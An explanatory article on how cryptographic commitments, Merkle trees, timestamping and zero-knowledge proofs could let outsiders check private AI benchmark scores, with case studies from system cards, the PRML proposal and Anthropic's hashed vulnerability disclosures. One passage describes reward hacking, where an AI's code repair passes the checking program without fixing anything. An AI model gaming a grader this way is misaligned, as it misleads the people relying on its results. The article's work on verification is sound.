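# Cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs for private AI benchmark results

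## What does a private benchmark score ask outsiders to believe?

A benchmark is a standard test of what an AI model can do. Developers use benchmarks to compare models, advertise new ones and help decide whether a model is safe to release. Many well-known benchmarks are public, so anyone with access to a model can repeat the test. With a private benchmark, the developer runs the test in-house, on questions that outsiders can't read and sometimes on a model they can't use, and then publishes the score. Cryptography offers ways to check parts of such a claim while the questions and the model stay hidden. The two main ones are commitments, which fix a secret in advance, and zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a computation on secret data gave a certain result.

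The *task set* is the questions or jobs in a benchmark, with the materials and rules for grading them. A task can be a multiple-choice question or a broken program to repair. The *scaffold* is the software around the model during the test, including its prompts, tools, memory, retries, and limits on time or tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The *grader* decides whether an attempt succeeded, and can be a person, a second model, or a program that runs the repaired code and checks for errors. The *score* is usually the share of tasks passed.

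Newcomers tend to underrate how much a score depends on the scaffold, the software that connects a model to the test. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts a model in unfamiliar environments where it must work out the rules. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives the model's score as 99.9%. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, scored the same model at 63%, and a new adapter between the model and the test environment raised that by 36 points to 99%, according to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze.

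### Why developers keep tasks secret

Language models train on large collections of text, much of it from the web, where public benchmarks are also posted. If a model has trained on a benchmark's questions and answers, a high score may reflect memory. Researchers call this contamination. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) collects the evidence for it. One survey of popular models detected contamination of up to 45% on commonly used benchmarks. Another team built a new, non-public version of GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and saw accuracy fall by up to 13% in some model families. Those measurements cover models from 2024 and earlier, but contamination can still happen because people copy new benchmarks into code repositories, forum threads and derived datasets. An honest developer who filters out the original may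 still train on a copy. Developers do work on the problem. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Mythos Preview, for example, has a section on contamination and an appendix with the blocklist for Humanity's Last Exam, a public test of expert knowledge.

Benchmark makers have alternatives to secrecy. They can keep replacing the questions, but this takes a lot of work and makes scores hard to compare from one year to the next. Al-Lawati and colleagues propose publishing, in place of each question's text, the intermediate numbers that a model computes when reading it. A model could continue from those numbers to an answer but could not usefully train on them. Their position paper only sketches how to translate one model's numbers into another's. The expected answers would still appear in plain text, and the answer to an engineering task may be a company's own code.

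The other reason for secrecy is confidentiality. The most convincing test of whether a model can do AI research is real AI research, and a developer can draw many tasks from its own work, such as bugs its engineers fixed, training runs they sped up, and experiments they had to redesign. Publishing these tasks would reveal code and methods that competitors would like to have. Developers already withhold such material elsewhere. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's periodic account of the dangers its models pose, has a section on the scope of its redactions.

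Keeping tasks private and leaving the testing to a trusted third party stops leaks, but it also makes independent verification harder, as Al-Lawati and colleagues point out. And when tasks come from a developer's own engineering, the developer has access to them even if the public doesn't. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's training data includes private datasets. This gives an outsider reason to ask whether any test tasks were included, though it isn't evidence that they were.

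### What a recent system card discloses

Developers report most of these results in a *system card*, the document on tests and risks that accompanies a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), dated 17 November, covers two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its chapter on AI self-improvement, roughly a model's ability to do the research and engineering that leads to better models, has a section on the tests OpenAI used to assess whether a model reaches High, a level OpenAI defined itself. By OpenAI's assessment, Astra reached that level and Sol did not, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

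A smaller test in the same card, on biological research, illustrates how much a developer will disclose about private tasks. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, for which the company collected 21 experimental results from seven academics. They had obtained the results in 2025 or 2026 and had not yet shared them publicly. In each trial, the model receives the background to an experiment and a hypothesis, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. A reader therefore knows the size, source and age of the task set and what the model had to produce. The experiments have to stay private because the test works only while the results are absent from anything a model could have read. As a result, outsiders cannot examine the 21 results to judge whether they are hard or typical, or run the test on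 the model again.

Anthropic's cards follow a similar pattern for a number with greater consequences. The company's safety policy has a threshold for automated AI research, which Anthropic described in April 2026 as compressing two years of progress into one. It concluded that Mythos Preview did not cross the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. By September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic was basing its conclusion partly on "our internal measures", which did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. That summary gives the threshold and says which side of it the company believes it is on, but gives no measured value.

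In November, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic nonetheless judged that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not cross the threshold of 2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objected to that decision and described the general method behind such verdicts as collecting a lot of data and then going by feel. Whether or not his criticism is fair, the central estimate was so close to the threshold that the verdict depends on details of measurement, most of which are internal to the company.

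### Who holds the secrets

Private tests come in two arrangements. In the simpler one, *developer-held tasks*, the developer owns both the task set and the model, and outsiders see neither. Bio-Probe is an example because OpenAI assembled the test and has the model, although academics supplied the material. Outsiders have to rely entirely on the developer, which has a commercial interest in the result.

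With *evaluator-held tasks*, an outside organisation owns the task set and the developer owns the model. This is better for the public, but each owner has a reason not to share what it holds. If the evaluator sends its tasks to the developer's servers, the developer can record them and train on them. If the developer sends the model to the evaluator, it hands over its most valuable file. In practice, one side gives way or the two rely on a contract. Anthropic provided Mythos Preview to several external groups, including government organisations, for tests in areas such as cybersecurity and loss of control. METR tested the later Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic reported that METR's findings agreed with the company's own assessment.

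When an outside evaluator holds the tasks, a reader has the evaluator's word as well as the developer's. This adds considerable credibility, since the evaluator neither built the model nor sells it. But the reader still cannot see the tasks, and an evaluator working through a remote connection cannot see which model is answering. A cryptographic scheme for this arrangement has to keep the tasks secret from the developer and the model secret from the evaluator while both take part in the test, which is harder than keeping one party's secrets from the public.

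### A score of 62%, taken apart

Suppose that a developer makes the following announcement. Its engineers turned 200 pieces of their own past work into tasks, such as repairing a training script, making a slow computation faster, or finding out why an experiment failed. The new model solved 124 of the 200, or 62%. The tasks are confidential. So are the model's *weights*, the very large set of numbers that training produces and that makes the model what it is. The example is invented, and much simpler than the mixture of evidence in a real system card, but it has the advantage that every part of it can be counted. To accept the 62%, an outsider has to accept seven things:

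1. The developer fixed the tasks before the test.
2. The tasks represent the work they came from.
3. The model that ran is the one the developer names.
4. The model ran at full strength.
5. The run took place as the developer describes it.
6. The grading was correct.
7. The developer left out no other runs.

These are links in a chain, in the sense that one bad link spoils the score however sound the other six are.

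Outsiders must believe that the developer fixed the set of tasks before seeing the results. Suppose a model passes 124 of 200 tasks, or 62%. If the developer then quietly drops 20 of the 76 failures, the score rises to 124 out of 180, or 69%, even though every remaining task is real and the model did attempt it. The order of events can be unclear even without such a trick. OpenAI amended its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to clarify, among other things, which alignment tests (tests of whether the model behaves as intended) the company had built after training.

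Tasks fixed in advance may still be the wrong tasks. Engineers can most easily turn work into a task when it has a clear end and an automatic check, and much research has neither. The Mythos Preview card's chapter on autonomy includes task-based tests, an internal survey and worked examples of where the model fell short of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't think the tasks cover the whole job.

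A model's name does not specify exactly which version was tested. Anthropic takes "snapshots" of a model at various points during training and also has a "helpful only" version without safeguards. Its stated rule for the Mythos Preview card was to test the final snapshot with safeguards on, with exceptions noted, and some of the analyses under its safety policy used the helpful-only version. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so a score for one may or may not apply to the other.

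The score also depends on the model's safeguards, since a model may refuse a task it could have done, and on the scaffold and the limits on time and tokens. A developer wants a high score for a launch page, but may prefer a low one if a high score on dangerous or sensitive abilities would bring restrictions on the company. A clumsy scaffold or a short time limit can lower the score.

The description of a benchmark run can accidentally differ from the run itself. In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The card had described a grading change to the company's version of the BenchCAD test, but the runs behind the published scores did not yet include that change. Anthropic disclosed the error itself, and an outsider who had only the score could not have noticed it.

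Grading can go wrong even when the developer describes it accurately. A code repair will sometimes pass the checking program without fixing anything. Developers call this reward hacking, and the Mythos Preview card has a note on it in its section on research tasks. If 10 of the 124 passes in the example were like this, the true score would be 57%.

Omitted runs are the hardest item on the list for outsiders to detect. A model's answers usually vary slightly between runs, so a developer that runs the test five times and reports only the best result publishes an accurate but misleading score.

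### Three tools, in brief

A *hash* is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a file. A computer can calculate it almost instantly, but nobody can feasibly reconstruct the file from its fingerprint or find a different file with the same fingerprint.

A *commitment* is a published value that fixes a secret without revealing it. The developer in the example could publish a commitment to its 200 tasks before the test and reveal the tasks later. Anyone could then check that the tasks had not changed.

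A *zero-knowledge proof* shows that a stated computation on secret inputs gave a stated result, without revealing anything else about those inputs. The developer could use one to show that a specific hidden model answered a specific hidden task set, and that a specific grading program scored those answers at 124 out of 200.

A commitment can help outsiders check that the tasks were fixed, and a proof can help them check which model was used, how it was run, and the mechanical part of the grading. Neither covers how the engineers chose the 200 tasks, how hard they tried to get the best out of the model, or how many times they ran the benchmark, because these things happen outside the computation.

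## How does a published hash fix secret tasks in advance?

An outsider has to accept seven things about the 62%, and the easiest to check is that the developer fixed its 200 tasks in advance. The method, called *commit and reveal*, needs only ordinary software. The developer publishes a hash of the tasks before the test and releases some or all of them afterwards. If the developer has reworded a question or dropped one the model failed in the meantime, the hashes won't match.

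### From 200 files to one published value

The developer must first decide exactly which bytes to commit to, because a hash depends on the bytes and not on their meaning. *Hashing Specification*, nocherry's draft standard for benchmark makers, includes test values that show this. Under SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the five letters of "hello" give a value that begins 2cf24dba. With an invisible line break at the end, the value begins 5891b5b5. A text editor that adds line breaks when saving a file could therefore make an honest developer appear to have cheated.

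The remedy is a *canonical form*, a set of rules under which the same content always produces the same bytes. Under nocherry's rules, each task has its own file, the hash covers the file's raw bytes, and a list gives the names and hashes in a fixed order with no optional spaces. The draft avoids the hashes that Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code, already computes. Git adds a header to each file before hashing it, and its hash for a folder also depends on details such as whether a file is executable. An engineering task is usually a folder of instructions, broken code and data, so the developer would either hash the folder's contents by the same rules or pack them into one archive, removing dates and other details that vary between computers.

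Keeping one file per task also matters for the reveal, because a developer that hashes all 200 tasks as a single file must later reveal either all of them or none.

The developer then generates a random 256-bit string, called a salt, for each task, puts it in front of the task file and hashes the two together. Each task has its own salt so that revealing one task doesn't help anyone work out the others. The developer must store the salts as carefully as the tasks. If it loses one, it can no longer open the commitment to that task, and outsiders can't tell whether it lost the salt or is withholding the task.

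The developer now has 200 hashes and combines them into one with a Merkle tree. It hashes the 200 values in pairs to get 100 new ones, hashes those in pairs to get 50, and continues until a single value remains, moving any unpaired value up a level unchanged. This final value is the *root*, and it fits on one line of text. The developer publishes the root and the number of tasks, obtains a timestamp for the root, and runs the test. If the number weren't published, the developer could commit to 220 tasks, reveal the best 200 and hide the rest.

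After the test, the developer can publish all the files and salts so that anyone can rebuild the whole tree. This is the most convincing reveal, but it also exposes the company's code and means the benchmark can no longer be used as a private test. So the developer may prefer to reveal only some tasks, such as those whose contents have since become public.

### Opening one task out of four

A tree of four tasks can show how a partial reveal works. H is the hash function, and A, B, C and D are the salted hashes of tasks 1 to 4.

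```
               root = H(E, F)
              /              \
       E = H(A, B)        F = H(C, D)
        /      \           /      \
       A        B         C        D
    task 1   task 2    task 3   task 4
```

Suppose the developer has published the root and now wants to reveal task 3 alone. It releases the file for task 3, the salt for task 3, and the two hashes D and E. A reader then makes four checks:

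1. Hash the salt and the file together, which gives C.
2. Hash C with D, which gives F.
3. Hash E with F, which gives a root.
4. Compare this root with the published one.

The reader has learned all of task 3 and nothing useful about the other three tasks, since D and E are only hashes of salted material. The developer could not have swapped in a different file, because that would change C, and therefore F and the root. To keep the same root, the developer would have to find two different inputs with the same hash somewhere on the path from C to the root.

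With 200 tasks, the path has at most eight steps, so the developer releases the file, its salt and up to eight hashes, which add at most 256 bytes. For a set this small, the tree is mostly a convenience, because the developer could instead publish all 200 salted hashes as a 6,400-byte list, and a reader could check a revealed task against its line. Trees are worth using when there are millions of items, or when a later proof has to refer to the whole set by one short value.

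Anyone building such a tree should also put a marker byte in front of each hash input to distinguish tasks from pairs of hashes. Without it, the 64 bytes of the pair C and D could be read as a 32-byte salt followed by a 32-byte file, and the developer could claim to reveal a task that never existed. This is a minor flaw because the file would be gibberish, but one extra byte per input prevents it.

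### Hiding, and the trouble with short answers

A commitment is *hiding* if the published value doesn't help outsiders work out the secret. Cryptographers define this with a game. An outsider writes two files, the developer secretly commits to one of them, and the outsider has to guess which one. The commitment is hiding if no feasible amount of computing lets the outsider guess correctly noticeably more than 50% of the time.

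The outsider can win this game against a plain hash by hashing both files and comparing the results with the published hash. The weakness does most damage when the secret is short. Suppose the answer to one task is a whole number below a million, such as the line number of a bug, and the developer publishes its plain hash. An attacker can find the answer without reversing SHA-256, which nobody can do, by hashing every number below a million and looking for a match. One graphics card can compute a billion hashes a second, so this takes a thousandth of a second. A 256-bit salt stops the attack because the attacker would have to repeat the million guesses for each of about 10^77 possible salts.

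Long files are much harder to guess, but with a plain hash, anyone with a copy of a task, such as a former employee, could still check whether it is in the benchmark. nocherry's draft hashes files without a salt so that a standard command can check them. A benchmark maker who follows the draft but has guessable tasks could get the same protection as a salt by putting a long random string inside each file.

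*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposed a different use of hashes, in which the questions are public and only the answers are hidden. It was designed for exams on dangerous topics such as bioterrorism, where an ordinary answer key would also serve as a manual. Several experts write questions and hash their own answers. An auditor sends each expert the others' questions, and the experts answer those and hash their answers too. The auditor keeps the questions that enough experts answered and on which the hashes agree, and so can check the exam's quality without seeing any answers. The auditor then publishes the questions with their hashed answers. Anyone can put the questions to a model, hash its replies and count the matches.

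Hashmarks also has a salt, but a weaker one, because the experts hash each answer together with its question, which everybody can read. This prevents an attacker from using one table of hashed answers on every question, but it doesn't make the answer to any single question harder to guess. To make guessing harder, Bricman uses a deliberately slow hash function, with settings at which one processor core computes about one hash a minute. The million candidates that took a millisecond would now need almost two years on that core.

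This protection is weaker than it sounds. An attacker with a thousand cores would finish in 17 hours, and a language model can shorten the list of candidates. A model that usually gets a question wrong may still have the right answer among its hundred most likely guesses, which one core can check in less than two hours. Bricman describes this attack and partly accepts it, arguing that the scheme only has to make guessing hard enough that attackers look elsewhere. That argument gets weaker as models get better at guessing. Bricman also considered revealing only the number of correct answers, but an attacker could change one answer at a time and see whether the count changed.

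A more basic obstacle for AI research tasks is that Hashmarks needs questions with exactly one correct wording, such as the standard name of a chemical, because two answers that differ by one character have unrelated hashes. A research task such as repairing a training script can have many correct solutions.

### Binding, and twelve winners of one election

A commitment is *binding* if the developer can't open it to two different secrets. Every hash matches endlessly many files, since there are more possible files than 256-bit values, so binding depends on nobody being able to find two files with the same hash. Such a pair is called a *collision*, and a hash function is *collision resistant* if finding one is infeasible.

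A commitment needs a hash function for which nobody can feasibly find a collision, meaning two files with the same hash. A function that is impossible to reverse isn't enough, because the committer chooses both files. Someone forging a match for another person's file has to match one fixed hash, but a cheating committer can keep changing both files until any two versions match. This takes far fewer attempts, for the same reason that you need 253 other people for an even chance that one of them shares your birthday, but only 23 people for an even chance that some two of them share one. For a good 256-bit hash function, matching a fixed hash takes about 2^256 attempts and finding a collision takes about 2^128. At a billion attempts a second, finding a collision would still take around 10^22 years, so the main risk is a flaw in the function that makes collisions easier to find.

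MD5, an older function, has such a flaw. In *Predicting the winner of the 2008 US Presidential Elections*, Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2007) showed how this flaw could be used to fake a prediction. They announced in November 2007 that they had used a Sony PlayStation 3 to work out who would win. They published only the MD5 hash of the document that named the winner, saying they did not want to influence voters. Further down the same page, they explained that they had made twelve PDF files with the same hash, each naming a different winner. The names included Barack Obama, John McCain, Paris Hilton and Oprah Winfrey. After the election, they could have published the file with the right name and thrown the other eleven away.

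Each PDF contained an image that didn't show on the page and whose contents the researchers could choose freely. Their method took two files with different beginnings and computed filler for the hidden images that gave both files the same hash. They joined pairs of files this way, then pairs of pairs, until all twelve had the same hash after eleven steps. Each step took less than two days on the PlayStation and one PC. An earlier version of the method had needed thousands of PCs running for months. The announcement of that year's Nobel Peace Prize winner prompted Stevens and colleagues to add four candidates to their original eight, and they did not have to redo any earlier work.

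A reader who received the winning file would have seen that its hash matched, and even a bit-by-bit inspection would not have revealed the eleven other files. The same technique had more serious uses. Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger (2012), in *Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 and applications*, describe how a commercial certification authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites, signed what looked like an ordinary website certificate. The signature was also valid for a second certificate with the same hash, which made the researchers a certification authority too.

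In all these cases the researchers had to find the collision before they published the hash or obtained the signature. Once a hash is public, a committer who hasn't already prepared a collision has to find different data that produces that exact hash, just as anyone else would. So if somebody discovers a way to make SHA-256 collisions in 2030, commitments from 2026 won't become worthless unless the committer could already make collisions in 2026.

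There is no public sign that anyone can now find a collision in full SHA-256. *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT* (Alamgir, Nejati and Bright, 2024) attributes the trust in SHA-256 to more than twenty years of intense scrutiny. The function scrambles each block of data in 64 steps, and cryptanalysts measure their progress by attacking versions with fewer steps. The record for a collision attack was 31 steps from 2013 until 2026, when *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised it to 37. A few months later, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) reported the first practical attack on 35 steps in *Pushing the Limit of Memory-efficient Collision Attack Framework for SHA-2*. Their attacks on 36 and 37 steps remain theoretical, and their attempt at 38 failed. The record rose by six steps within a year after more than a decade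 without change, but it is still 27 steps short of the full function.

However, the public literature may not reflect what an AI developer can do. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at both companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies are withholding their methods and restricting access to the findings, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). Nothing they have made public suggests that SHA-256 is affected. They say the US post-quantum standards are unaffected, and one of those, a signature scheme called SLH-DSA, is built from hash functions. This is mildly reassuring at best, because its designers made sure it would not depend on collision resistance.

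Still, a commitment is meant to restrain the party that makes it, and here that party does cryptanalysis in private with some of the best tools in the world. A simple precaution would be to publish two roots for the same tasks, computed with unrelated hash functions such as SHA-256 and SHA-3. To cheat, the party would then need files that collide under both functions.

### What else has to go under the hash

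Suppose that the developer commits to its 200 tasks and nothing else. It cannot now drop the tasks the model failed without leaving a gap, but it can still improve the score after seeing the results by changing the rules around them. A useful commitment therefore covers the whole test:

- **The graders.** These include checking programs and reference answers and, where another model does the grading, that model's version and instructions.
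- **The software images.** An image is a complete snapshot of the system in which a task runs, with all its libraries. A newer library can make a broken script work.
- **The scoring rule.** If the developer decides afterwards that ten of the 76 failures were technical crashes and don't count, 124 out of 200 becomes 124 out of 190, or 65%.
- **The pass threshold**, where the score leads to a verdict, for instance about whether the model needs stronger safeguards.
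- **The scaffold**, complete with its settings.
- **The number of runs, and how they combine.** A model that solves 62% of tasks on one attempt would solve almost 95% given three attempts at each, if every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so the gain would be smaller, but it would still be large enough to make a score meaningless without the rule.

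A developer can put the hash of the model's weights in the same package. For a large item such as a software image, the package needs only the hash.

The scoring rule, the threshold and the number of runs don't have to be secret. The developer can print them in plain text next to the root, which is better for readers than a hash. The developer has reason to keep only the tasks, the graders and perhaps the scaffold secret.

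Fixing everything in advance also locks in any mistakes. In any set of 200 engineering tasks, a few graders will probably turn out to be wrong, and the developer will learn this from the results. A sensible practice would be to correct the grader, publish the reason, and report the score under both the old and new versions. Few readers will care if the two scores differ by one point, but they will want to see the corrections if the difference is ten.

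### Dating the hash

A hash on the developer's own website is poor evidence of a date, because the developer controls the page. One old solution is to print the hash in a small newspaper advertisement, since thousands of people keep copies and nobody can recall them. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (1991), Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta looked for a digital equivalent. A company that dates people's hashes could also sell false dates, so they had the service include a hash of earlier receipts in each new receipt, which makes a chain. To insert a backdated receipt, the service would have to alter all the later ones, which its customers already have. They also proposed a version with no central service, in which the document's own hash selects a random group of people to sign and date it, so a cheat could not choose whom to corrupt.

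A developer can timestamp a hash in three convenient ways. RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, describes the simplest. The developer sends the hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time, signs the result and sends it back. The authority never sees the tasks, but everyone has to trust its clock and its honesty. Rekor is a public log that the open-source project Sigstore runs mainly to record signatures on software. It stores its entries in a Merkle tree that only grows, so anyone who watches the log can detect a deleted or altered entry. OpenTimestamps gathers many people's hashes into a Merkle tree and writes the root into the Bitcoin blockchain. The date is accurate only to within a few hours, but forging it would require redoing the enormous computation behind every Bitcoin block since.

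The discoveries by Anthropic and OpenAI may matter more for these dates than for the hashes. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) argues that 256-bit elliptic curves, which many digital signatures use, are probably broken or much weaker than cryptographers had thought. It infers this from a US government list of algorithms to look out for. Neither the government nor the two companies have confirmed it, though The Hacker News reported that in March 2027 Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting one type of 256-bit elliptic-curve key used by certification authorities. If Valsorda is right, someone with the attack could forge a receipt, with any date, from any timestamp authority that signs with these curves. A developer with such a receipt should soon have it timestamped again by an authority with a stronger signature. OpenTimestamps is less exposed because its dates depend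 on hashing.

All of these services establish that a file existed *by* a certain date. To show that it was made *after* a date, the developer can include something nobody could have known earlier, such as a freshly published random number. The US standards agency NIST publishes a new one every minute, and a network of organisations called drand does so every few seconds. The drand network produces its values with pairing-based signatures, which are also on the list that Valsorda quotes. Anyone who broke its key could compute future values early, so the hash of the latest Bitcoin block may be the safer choice for now. If the package contains a value published at nine o'clock on 1 March and has a timestamp from ten past nine, the developer must have finished it within those ten minutes. This dates only the finished package, and the tasks inside it could be years old.

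Even an accurately dated commitment doesn't show when the test took place. The developer could run all 200 tasks in February, discard 20 failures, commit to the remaining 180 in March, and still pass every check when announcing 69% in April.

A developer can narrow the gap by reusing the committed tasks. If it commits in March 2026 and tests every model it releases over the next two years on the same set, the later models probably didn't exist when it chose the tasks. It can also make the run depend on a public random value that appears only after the commitment, for example by using the value to set the random choices a model makes as it writes. The records of the run could then not be older than the value. But to confirm that the model used the value, someone would have to check a proof of this or rerun the model, which most outsiders can't do.

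### One hash among many

The twelve election files depended on a broken hash function. Even with a secure one, a cheat can get almost the same effect by making twelve ordinary commitments, one for each candidate, and timestamping them all before the election. Afterward, the cheat reveals only the correct prediction. The hiding property that keeps an honest developer's tasks secret also keeps the other eleven predictions secret.

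The same trick works with a benchmark. Suppose the developer makes 20 separate commitments, each to a random 100 of its 200 tasks, and labels each selection "the benchmark". The model solves 62% of the full 200, but its score will vary by chance from one selection to another, and the best of the 20 scores will typically be about 68%. The developer opens that commitment. Its tasks are real, its timestamp predates the test, and the model did solve 68 of the 100.

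Timestamping services do little to prevent this. An authority gives its receipts to the customer and doesn't have to disclose how many it issued. OpenTimestamps combines many users' hashes before recording anything on the blockchain. Entries in a public log are visible, but a bare hash doesn't show which benchmark it belongs to, and the developer can make entries under more than one identity.

The usual remedy is a registry that lists every commitment, who made it, what it is for, and when the owner expects to open it. Under the registry's key rule, a score counts only if its commitment is listed and the developer also accounts for all its other entries. A developer that registered 20 versions of one benchmark and opened only one would then have 19 unopened entries next to its name. The leading medical journals have had a similar rule since 2005, refusing to publish clinical trials whose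 organisers did not register them in advance.

A registry has its own weak points. A developer could register some versions through a subsidiary or a friendly contractor. The registry's operator could show different lists to different people, unless outsiders keep copies and compare them. A developer could also run a test privately without registering anything, which would leave no entry for it to explain.

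### PRML, a current proposal

PRML, short for Pre-Registered ML Manifest, combines several of these pieces. It is the work of one person, who set up an Estonian company called Falsify in August 2026. It mainly addresses the pass threshold. When a company reports that a model "passed at 85%", outsiders usually can't tell whether the company chose that threshold before or after seeing the result.

Before a test, the user fills in nine fields in a short text file. In the first public draft these were the format version, an identifier, the time of creation, the metric, the comparison (such as "at least"), the threshold, the dataset with its hash, the random seed, and the name of whoever is making the claim. The software puts the file in canonical form, hashes it with SHA-256 and gets an RFC 3161 timestamp. The user can also enter the hash in Rekor, and there is a public registry. After the test,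 anyone can run a checking program offline, which returns pass, fail or tampered. A benchmark like the 200 tasks would also need fields for the grader and the scaffold.

According to PRML's page on PyPI, the public library of Python software, a timestamp doesn't show that the run came later or that the result is true. On Manifund, a fundraising site for projects, Falsify describes the missing link between the commitment and evidence from the run as the main technical gap. Building that link is the largest item in its $30,000 plan.

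The same page makes a reasonable case that the need exists. Falsify read all 29 published case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds, and found that a reader could work out the decision rule in three of them. The page also cites Evaluation Cards, a project for documenting benchmarks, whose preregistration field was filled in for a share of 635 benchmarks that rounded to 0.0%.

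However, very few people use PRML. At the end of August 2026, its author wrote on Manifund that adoption was close to zero, with no paid pilot and no outside funding. The UK's AI Security Institute lists a PRML adapter for Inspect, its testing framework, in a catalogue of extensions, but this doesn't mean that the institute uses it. In September, IANA, the body that keeps the internet's lists of technical names, registered a label for PRML files, but this isn't evidence of adoption either, because any documented format can apply for one.

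Nobody outside the project has reviewed its security either. Falsify's software has versions in four programming languages that agree with one another, but the same person wrote them all. Manifund's *independent cryptographic review of prml*, a second appeal, seeks $6,000 to pay someone to try to break PRML. Among other things, the reviewer would test binding by checking whether a sealed commitment can open to two different sets of criteria. The appeal had raised nothing, and it lists as a risk that PRML could still have only one user after a successful review.

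Falsify considers the best objection so far to be one from an assurance firm, which said its own assessment plans already fix the criteria before testing. A hash adds little for clients who trust the firm. It adds more when a developer does its own testing, but then somebody has to require it. Falsify has set a deadline of 1 February 2027 for finding such a party. It will stop developing PRML and only maintain it unless, by then, at least one organisation requires a PRML receipt before accepting a test result, Falsify has one paying customer, or one testing framework has PRML built in as an option.

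## What happened when commitments were used in practice?

PRML had almost no users, but two better-known groups sealed documents in 2026 and promised to reveal them later. Anthropic published hashes of reports on security flaws its model had found, and a group of mathematicians set research questions for AI systems and encrypted the answers. Neither group sealed a benchmark, but a developer that committed to its 200 tasks would face many of the same practical problems.

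### Fifteen hashes and a promise

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It gave access to only about 50 organisations, according to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), so most outsiders could not repeat the tests. Anthropic also could not publish most of its evidence. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues explained that day, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026), that over 99% of the flaws were still unfixed, so publishing details would have helped attackers.

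They published 15 hashes instead, using SHA-3-224, a hash function with a 224-bit output. Seven are hashes of written reports, and eight are of *proofs of concept*, programs that demonstrate a flaw or carry out an attack. Three reports seem to be paired with programs, so the 15 hashes probably cover 12 findings. The findings include two attacks on web browsers, three ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a computer, three flaws in cryptography software, and a way to bypass a phone's lock screen.

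Anthropic promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 90 plus 45 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party. Documents for flaws reported by 7 April were therefore due by 20 August. But the post doesn't give the reporting date for each hash, so readers can't work out exactly when each document was due.

Carlini and colleagues don't mention using a salt, but this matters little for documents too long to guess. They say they rely on pre-image resistance, the difficulty of working back from a hash to a file, and that "for similar reasons" they could not later reveal a different file. That last claim actually depends on collision resistance. As far as anyone knows, SHA-3-224 has that property too, so the mistaken explanation doesn't weaken the commitments.

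In a footnote, they concede that the hashes prove nothing about the contents of the files, which "could be empty". A reader can rule out empty files, because without a salt they all have the same SHA-3-224 hash, which begins 6b4e0342, and none of the 15 hashes begins that way. But the files could still contain gibberish or describe flaws that don't exist.

Anthropic claimed to have found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity, so even 15 excellent documents would cover only a small part of its claim. Outside contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. Anthropic's figure was partly an extrapolation, which assumed that the remaining reports would turn out similarly.

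### What Anthropic has opened

On 17 July, the post still showed all 15 hashes and linked to none of the documents. By then, Anthropic was making its disclosures through a separate public ledger, with a new hash for each finding. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, reported the ledger's launch to a security mailing list on 23 May. At that point, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to the maintainers of 281 open-source projects. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of fixes for 629. The ledger then had 7,349 entries, including findings that Anthropic had not yet reported.

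The new scheme is more precise than the April one. Each hash covers a file in canonical form with fixed fields, such as the project, the location of the flaw, a description and the steps to reproduce it. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains how to check an opened entry by downloading the file, computing its SHA-3-512 hash and comparing the result with the ledger. The fields don't include a salt, but they include an identifier and a creation time that stay secret until the opening, which makes the contents harder to guess.

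What a reader gets from an opening varies a great deal, as three flaws in cryptography software show.

The **Botan** library checked whether a website's certificate had the same name and key identifier as a trusted one, but not whether it was the same certificate. An attacker could copy both details and impersonate any site. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan*, which the company opened on 2 June, includes the whole hashed file, with the faulty lines of code and commands for reproducing the attack. OSV's *CVE-2026-34580* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws, independently confirms the flaw and gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

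One of the 15 April hashes probably covers the same flaw. Carlini and colleagues mention a certificate bypass that became public on the day of their post, and OSV lists that date for the Botan bypass. But the file in the ledger has a recorded creation date of 14 May, so it cannot be the file Anthropic hashed in April, and opening the ledger entry did not open the April hash.

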